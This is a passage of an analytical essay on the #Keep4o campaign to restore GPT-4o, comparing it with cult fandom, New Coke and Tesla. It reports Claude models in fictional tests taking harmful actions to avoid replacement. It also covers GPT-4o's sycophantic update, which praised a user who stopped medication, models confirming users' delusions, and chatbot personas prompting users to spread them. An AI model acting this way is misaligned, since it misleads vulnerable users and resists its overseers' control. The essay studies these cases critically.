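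The researchers then asked the original and warm versions questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. On plain questions, the warm versions' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average, a relative increase of about 60%. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.

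Retraining can itself damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten coldly. Error rates for the cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth caused the warm models' extra errors. The warm models still did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so a company that relied on such tests could miss the problem.

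These results are awkward for #Keep4o, because many users valued GPT-4o most when they were sad, and the warm models lost the most accuracy when users expressed sadness. But the researchers made their models warmer than the originals, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o's own warmth caused its mistakes. They also don't claim that making a model warmer always makes it less accurate. They suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. Campaigners could reasonably ask a company to try that.

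### How do people rate conversations that may mislead them?

Experiments last a few minutes, and the participants know they are in a study. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025 in *Who's in Charge?*. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. The team looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would give the user false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions.

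Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Claude rarely invented the false belief. More often, it agreed too readily with something the user already suspected, and the user built on the answer and asked for more agreement. In some conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", whereas a film can't endorse a fan's strange theory about it.

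To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

The ratings differed when there were signs that the harm had happened. Conversations in which users adopted a false belief still scored above average, but those in which users acted against their own values, or let Claude's moral judgement replace theirs, scored well below it. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later wrote that "it wasn't me". People can regret a message, but someone who has adopted a false belief usually doesn't know it is false, so high ratings are least reassuring when the danger is delusion.

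The ratings don't prove that users liked these conversations because they were risky. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a less agreeable one. People who rate a chatbot may also differ from those who don't. Another Claude model classified the conversations, and more than 95% of its labels fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since random guesses would meet it about 63% of the time if all the levels were equally common.

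### Does trust make people discount warnings?

Nobody appears to have tested whether people who trust an agreeable chatbot become less willing to believe warnings about it. Cheng and colleagues asked participants about their own conduct and about the chatbot, but didn't show them any criticism of the chatbot. The closest evidence is that the agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider that person's point of view. Users of such a chatbot may therefore hear less criticism of their own conduct, but this doesn't show that they would reject criticism of the chatbot.

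There are also reasons to doubt the inference. The experiment with labels shows that people can trust an adviser less and still be influenced just as much. People can also trust a model's advice about a quarrel and still believe it gave a suicidal teenager terrible advice.

Researchers could assign people to use either an agreeable or a blunt version of the same model for several weeks, then show everyone an accurate report of that model's failures. If a model's agreeableness makes people discount warnings about it, users of the agreeable version should find the report less convincing. Both groups should respond alike to a report about a model they had never used.

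Such a study could also examine what happens when fans ask a model about its critics, which film fans can't do with a film. A GPT-4o user could paste a critical article into the chat and ask whether it was fair. If the model tended to agree with its users, its answer would have depended more on how they asked than on what the article said. An admirer would probably have received a rebuttal, while a worried user might have been told that the criticism was right.

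### Do models help to write their own defence?

Some critics suspect that a model can recruit its users to campaign for it. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a search through hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts. Lopez found users who posted texts on behalf of chatbot personas, many of which were preoccupied with spirals. Some posts contained "seeds", passages that could produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. According to Lopez, such cases were almost unknown before January 2025 and multiplied that April, and the vast majority began with GPT-4o.

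Lopez calls a persona parasitic only if it harms the user, and notes that biological parasites needn't intend anything. Lopez writes that most cases "seem parasitic in nature to me", mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs. One reader quoted an earlier version of the essay, which said most cases were "clearly" parasitic, and called the claim "deeply unsupported".

The numbers are uncertain too. Lopez recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. Even the low end of that guess is about 17 times the number recorded, and Lopez admitted that the data collection was poorly organised. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes the same search in nearly the same words, so it isn't independent support.

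Readers of the essay also disagreed about who was responsible. One thought that people who believe a persona can suffer may be posting to help it, out of misguided kindness rather than because of an infection. Lopez replied that many were also motivated by an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot had encouraged. Another reader compared the posts to chain letters, which spread because they include instructions to copy them. A text can spread this way even if the chatbot has no plan.

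Some evidence from outside Reddit suggests that chatbots can encourage misguided campaigning. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 conversations in which Claude users came to believe elaborate falsehoods about subjects including AI consciousness and corporate abuse. Some of these users prepared public announcements, but the researchers don't say how many of the announcements were about AI.

None of this shows that GPT-4o wrote the #Keep4o campaign. Lopez's cases mostly concern personas that promote themselves and others like them, whereas #Keep4o's members want a company to restore a product. There appears to be no published count of how many of their posts a model drafted, and a reliable one would be hard to produce. Detection software that wrongly flags 5% of human writing would flag about 3,000 of the 61,846 posts in Wu's collection even if people had written them all. Wu found posts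 in 38 languages, so some campaigners may have used AI only to translate their own words.

*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, examines what the comparison with parasites predicts. One prediction for #Keep4o would be that the campaign fades once its members can no longer talk to GPT-4o. Yet it continued for months after most of them lost access. Some members could still use an older version through the API. Others may have had help from a different chatbot, but a petition drafted with a competitor's model is hardly evidence that GPT-4o was sustaining the campaign.

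People use AI to write ordinary letters to landlords and insurers, and a tenant's complaint about a leaking roof is no less valid because ChatGPT wrote it. Someone who had already decided to protest GPT-4o's retirement and asked the model to improve a petition was using it in the same way. It would be more troubling if the user had only mentioned being sad about the retirement and GPT-4o had proposed a campaign, or if GPT-4o had raised the subject itself. Researchers would need the conversations to tell these cases apart, because the finished petitions could look identical.

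The users' attachment may also reflect real help. Cheng and colleagues based their imagined disputes on cases where Reddit users had judged the writer to be wrong, so those experiments can't show how encouragement affects someone who deserves it. A person who went back to work after months of GPT-4o's encouragement has a good reason to value the model, even if it would have encouraged a bad plan just as warmly.

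## What changes when a company runs the thing admired?

Studios have tried for years to make cult films on purpose. In 2006, after people online began joking about the title *Snakes on a Plane*, New Line Cinema shot extra scenes for them, including a line for Samuel L. Jackson that fans had invented. Ticket sales were disappointing, but a film owned by a company can still have a cult following, so the comparison with cult fandom also holds for GPT-4o, which OpenAI owns. The bigger difference is that after people had become attached to GPT-4o, OpenAI could retrain it, send their messages to another model, or switch it off.

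### Fans and money

Fan scholars have long argued about commerce. In *From Fan Culture/Community to the Fan World*, Hills (2017) discusses a common division between "traditional" fans, who belong to a community, and "brand fans", who can follow a company's products without one. Hills thinks this division may be too simple. Fans often accept other fans who sell them T-shirts or hand-dyed yarn. The media scholar Oliver Carter calls such sellers "fantrepreneurs".

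#Keep4o doesn't fit the division either. Many of its members paid for ChatGPT, but they also formed a community, collected their own evidence and turned on the company. Then they offered to pay it extra to bring GPT-4o back.

Carter's *Making European Cult Cinema* (2018) is about fans who make and sell magazines, T-shirts and DVDs. Carter accuses fan scholars, many of whom are fans themselves, of celebrating fans as rebels and neglecting the economics. Proctor, in *Review Essay*, calls that charge "patently ludicrous" and lists dozens of studies that Carter missed, including one about Fox's sale of *Buffy* props on eBay and another about fans who sell knitwear. Proctor still thinks studying fan production as an economy is valuable.

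Carter argues that even the things fans give away aren't entirely free, because somebody else can profit from them. This matters more for chatbots than for films. When a *Buffy* fan posts a story online, Fox may get some publicity, but the old episodes stay the same. When a ChatGPT user clicks thumbs up, OpenAI can use that click to train the model that everyone else talks to.

### How users' ratings helped to produce a flatterer

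The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows what can go wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), every update to the model went through reinforcement learning. In this process, the model writes replies, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply.

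The weight given to each signal can decide which reply wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 8 for quality and 5 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 80% of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the two count equally, the flattering reply wins by 7.5 to 6.5, and training makes the model more flattering even though nobody intended it.

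The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked good on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automated tests mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, OpenAI also gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The group seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it despite doubts from some expert testers, which were more about tone and style than sycophancy. The company later called that decision "the wrong call".

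The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving and changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides complimenting users, the model had fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law cites a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth".

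OpenAI had published a shorter explanation a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A thumbs up records how somebody felt about a reply when they read it. Someone who quits a job because ChatGPT called the plan brilliant may regret it a month later, but is unlikely to go back and change the rating.

Film studios also change films to please test audiences. Paramount replaced the ending of *Fatal Attraction* (1987) after preview audiences disliked the original. But it did so before the film's release, so admirers and critics could argue about the same ending. OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o while people were using it, and their reactions helped determine the changes.

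Some of what people loved about GPT-4o may therefore have come from other users' ratings. That doesn't make their affection foolish, any more than it's foolish to like a restaurant that changes its recipes to suit its customers.

OpenAI promised to block the release of future models over personality problems, even if users rated them well. According to Georgetown Law, by the end of July 2025 the company had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged an independent check of them. Both admirers and critics of GPT-4o could reasonably object to the lack of detail and outside review.

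### New Coke and the return of GPT-4o

Coca-Cola had also trusted a comparison test too much. Before it changed its recipe in April 1985, it ran taste tests with nearly 200,000 people, and more of them preferred the new, sweeter drink. The tests measured which taste people preferred, but not how they would feel about losing the old drink. By June the company was getting about 1,500 calls a day. Protesters formed a group called Old Cola Drinkers of America, and a man in San Antonio bought $1,000 worth of the old drink from a bottler. After 79 days, the company announced it would bring back the old recipe as Coca-Cola Classic.

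OpenAI launched GPT-5 on a Thursday in August 2025, and by Sunday Altman had said that GPT-4o would return. According to Platformer, he admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake, and said ChatGPT would start showing which model was answering. 量子位 calls this the only fight that #Keep4o has won.

The two reversals differed in who got the product back and for how long. Anyone could buy Coca-Cola Classic in shops, where it soon outsold the new drink. OpenAI gave GPT-4o back only to paying subscribers. Coca-Cola Classic stayed on sale for decades, whereas OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT six months after restoring it.

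Both cases show that a company can underestimate people's attachment to a product when it asks only which of two products they prefer. They don't show that the protesters were right about quality. Many people who wanted the old Coke back might well have chosen the new one in a blind test, and some of GPT-4o's admirers might choose a newer model in a similar test.

### What can fans keep?

A film can survive its owner's neglect because other people have copies. George Lucas altered the original *Star Wars* films in 1997, and fans who preferred the earlier versions later reconstructed them from old discs and prints. The BBC wiped many early episodes of *Doctor Who*, but the soundtrack of every missing episode survives because viewers recorded the sound at home.

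GPT-4o's users have something like those soundtracks in their saved conversations, which preserve what the model wrote but don't let users ask it anything new. Online games are a closer comparison, because they also stop working when the company turns off its servers. NCSoft closed *City of Heroes* in 2012, but a few fans had obtained the game's code and ran it secretly for years. In 2024 the company licensed a version run by fans. GPT-4o's admirers would need the model's weights to do something similar.

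A company that runs a chatbot can also influence what the chatbot tells users about its own replacement. The #keep4o movement alleges that, after announcing GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI instructed the model to describe the move to a newer one as "positive, safe, and beneficial". If that is true, people who went to GPT-4o for comfort about losing it were talking to a model with instructions to recommend its successor. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid making distressed users feel worse, but it also had a commercial interest in the advice, and users could not tell which motive mattered more.

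Companies rarely delete the models they retire, according to *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026). A company may therefore be able to bring a model back, but keeping it doesn't give users a right to its return.

### What has Anthropic promised?

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models the company uses heavily internally.

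Anthropic gives several reasons for retiring models more carefully. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and researchers can learn from old models. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced when they had no other way to object, and Anthropic hopes that more careful retirement will make such behaviour less likely. Most speculatively, it thinks models might have interests of their own.

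Anthropic doesn't promise to act on what models say in their retirement interviews. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for more support for users who valued a particular model. Anthropic then published a support page to help people change models.

A company can keep a model's weights without letting anyone use the model. Anthropic says the cost of offering old models rises roughly in proportion to how many it offers. It kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026, but has not committed to doing this for every future model. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called the promises "excellent first steps" but noted that the company still had to find practical ways to preserve access.

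Unlike a film archive's promise, this one lasts only as long as the company does, and outsiders can't easily check that the files are still there. Depositing the files with an independent archive would solve both problems, although the archive would need very good security.

*On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (#Keep4o Community, 2026), the campaign's case to OpenAI, praises Anthropic for these commitments and says Anthropic delayed retiring Claude Sonnet 4.5 because users asked. It proposes a Legacy Tier that would help control the cost by limiting subscribers to 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a day on a basic plan and 200,000 on a premium one. But freezing the model, as the campaign wants, would prevent OpenAI from retraining it to fix a newly discovered danger.

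### Should OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights?

The coalition that asked for the weights in July 2026 argued that releasing them would be safe. According to 量子位, it cited OpenAI's August 2024 safety report, which rated GPT-4o as low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and acting autonomously. But the report also rated GPT-4o's ability to persuade people as medium risk, which is closer to what worries the model's critics. The coalition also wants the March 2025 version, which came out seven months after the report.

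The petition *Open Source GPT-4o* points out that xAI released the weights of two older models, Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok-2.5 in August 2025. OpenAI supports open weights in principle. Its *Open weights and AI for all* argues that they help institutions that must keep control of sensitive data, and in July 2026 the company signed an open letter supporting such models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta*. But that support doesn't oblige OpenAI to release all of its own models.

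BlueBeba, the campaigner who asked for the weights in October, accuses OpenAI of calling GPT-4o outdated enough to retire but valuable enough to lock up forever. Both can be true, because a model can be too expensive to keep offering even if competitors could still learn something useful from it.

The best argument for releasing GPT-4o is that independent researchers could study it properly. They could test the version that ChatGPT's users knew, compare it with its successors and look for the causes of its dangerous replies. Newer open models already outperform GPT-4o on many tasks, so releasing it might not help hackers much.

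The best argument against releasing model weights comes from the April 2025 update. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version within days because it controlled the model. If it had published the weights, people could have kept using that version, and anyone could have trained it to ignore its remaining safeguards. A person in crisis might then use a copy with no safety routing and no company monitoring it for problems.

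Releasing the weights wouldn't free most admirers from relying on companies, either. *Open Source GPT-4o* estimates that the model has 200 billion to 500 billion weights, though OpenAI hasn't published the number. At one byte per weight, the model would need 200 to 500 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary home computer has, so most people would have to pay someone else to run it. They could at least choose between providers, unless the licence prevented it. The coalition wants a licence that allows commercial use, whereas *Save GPT-4o* asks only for a non-commercial research licence.

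The case for keeping GPT-4o's weights is much stronger than the case for publishing them, because storage is cheap and neither deletion nor publication can be undone. OpenAI could promise not to delete the model, which is the least the coalition has asked for, and let outside researchers test it under supervision. This wouldn't give anyone their companion back, but it would help settle the argument about safety, and OpenAI could still release the model later.

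### Tesla's defenders

Overrating a car or a chatbot could endanger people, including those who never chose to use it, while overrating a film like *Plan 9 from Outer Space* doesn't put anyone at risk. Tesla is a useful comparison because it has devoted owners and regulators have studied crashes involving its driver-assistance software. The software, sold as Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver must stay alert and ready to take over.

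In August 2022 a campaign group called the Dawn Project published a video of a Tesla hitting child-sized dummies. Some Tesla fans thought the test was rigged. One owner tried to prove it by having his car drive towards one of his children at about eight miles an hour. The car stopped. YouTube removed his video, and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, warned people never to use children in such tests. The demonstration was dangerous and proved very little, since software that fails once in a hundred attempts would usually pass it.

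In April 2024, NHTSA finished an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. It reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It concluded that Tesla hadn't done enough to keep drivers paying attention. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add more warnings, but further crashes led NHTSA to open another investigation into whether the recall had worked. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million cars after reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and broken other traffic laws.

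Tesla's defenders often reply that the driver was responsible and that the software saves lives. GPT-4o's admirers make similar arguments. Tesla publishes figures showing fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot, but people use it mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer anyway. A driver's mistake doesn't excuse the company if it could have foreseen that mistake and done more to prevent it.

In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old standing beside a parked car. The driver had been looking for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, and the company said it would appeal. Benavides Leon had no part in deciding whether using Autopilot was worth the risk.

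Devotion may not be the main reason people trust such systems too much. In a 2022 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 42% of regular Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The figure was 53% for users of General Motors' Super Cruise, which has no comparable fan movement, and 12% for users of Nissan's system. People may become complacent because a system usually works well, and fans may then defend a habit that other drivers share.

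Tesla's critics also have better evidence than GPT-4o's critics. Since 2021, carmakers have had to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance software to NHTSA. OpenAI had no similar federal duty to report mental health crises while GPT-4o was in ChatGPT. Requiring such reports could help both sides, because the reports might confirm the critics' fears or show that they were exaggerated.

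### Do devoted users influence regulation?

Tesla fans tried to influence the regulator directly. In 2021 NHTSA appointed Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who had criticised Autopilot, as a safety adviser. Thousands of people signed a petition against the appointment, and Cummings received death threats. NHTSA kept her out of matters involving Tesla. The fans' opposition wasn't the only reason for concern, because she had also been on the board of a company that supplied car sensors. The investigation continued without her and led to the recall.

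*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) argues that attachment to a model can make it harder for companies and regulators to change it. Naito collected 150 posts, more than 90% of them from X, from the two days after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Of the 74 Japanese posts, 58 (78%) expressed emotional attachment, compared with 29 of the 76 English posts (38%). The English posts contained more insults, criticism of companies, jokes and memes.

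The study's subtitle mentions attachment's impact on "regulatory acceptance", but Naito didn't measure it. None of the six categories used to sort posts covered whether the writer would accept a safety rule. Someone could miss GPT-4o terribly and still want the government to regulate chatbots.

The difference between the languages is also less certain than the percentages suggest. Naito didn't count jokes as attachment unless they showed a lasting bond, so an English speaker who joked about a real loss might be left out. Naito and a language model sorted the posts separately and disagreed about 27 of them, which is 82% agreement before correcting for chance. Naito reports 0.82 as the corrected figure, but it should be roughly 0.7.

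Later events give limited support to Naito's argument. Users made OpenAI back down in August 2025, but they couldn't stop it from retiring GPT-4o six months later. They didn't prevent government action either. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, and eight states sued OpenAI a year later.

#Keep4o has also taken its case to the United Nations. It made a written submission to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, the post by a sympathetic user of Google's Gemini. By that user's account, the submission argued that AI policy favours people with credentials and institutional support over those whom companies' decisions affect. The UN accepted submissions until 30 April 2026, according to IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and scheduled the meeting for 6 and 7 July in Geneva.

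The campaign's written contribution was one of many. A somewhat garbled transcript of the opening session, the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, appears to put the total at about 1,600. The contribution shows that #Keep4o could reach an international forum, but not that it changed anyone's mind. The campaigners will have another chance to make their case at the United Nations' next dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

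The #keep4o movement asked the US Federal Trade Commission and a Senate committee to investigate OpenAI for deceiving customers. It also prepared a survey of 645 users for the justice departments of California and Delaware. Among respondents with disabilities, 65% called GPT-4o a significant or essential aid. This result gives officials good reason to ask what disabled people lost, but it can't show how many disabled users felt this way, because the people most upset about losing GPT-4o were probably the most likely to answer.

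Some of the campaign's other claims would not hold up if a regulator checked them. It compares GPT-4o's effect on users' lives to that of antidepressants, but the survey had no comparison group and asked people to remember how they felt at different times. The movement also claims in its press release that Lai's study found a "neurological" form of bereavement, but Lai studied posts on X and took no brain measurements. Officials who notice such errors may take the campaign's better arguments less seriously.

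### Who benefits, and when is distrust justified?

Tesla gets free advertising when its fans defend it, and some of them own shares, so they may benefit too. The #Keep4o campaign's testimonies could help OpenAI argue that GPT-4o did a lot of good, but its records of OpenAI's broken assurances could help people suing the company. OpenAI also benefited from users' affection for the model. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* (2025) argues that a chatbot's friendliness increases engagement and revenue. The campaigners say thousands of people renewed their subscriptions because Altman had promised plenty of notice before retiring the model.

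Some of the campaign's demands would help a small business as much as somebody with an AI companion. Platformer recommended clear labels showing which model is answering and at least several months' notice before a company removes a model, except when there is a risk of catastrophic harm. Removing safety routing is different, because some users would get the conversations they want while others could lose protection in a crisis.

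GPT-4o's users have good reasons to distrust OpenAI, including its failure to signal safety routing clearly. Altman may have been telling the truth in October 2025 when he said the company had no plans to retire the model, but OpenAI later gave users 15 days' notice, which few people would consider plenty.

The movement goes much further and calls the affair a "calculated act of strategic theft". Part of its evidence is that OpenAI retired GPT-4o on the day Senator Elizabeth Warren had set as the deadline for the company to provide financial information. The shared date is weak evidence of a plot. Coca-Cola's president, Donald Keough, said "We are not that dumb, and we are not that smart" in 1985, when some people suspected the company had planned the outcry over its new recipe to sell more of the old one.

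Distrust of OpenAI is also a poor reason to trust GPT-4o. OpenAI trained the model, decided which tests it had to pass and wrote the safety report that the coalition cites when it asks for the model's weights. A user who doesn't believe the company's claim that GPT-5 is safer should be just as skeptical of its claim that GPT-4o was low risk.
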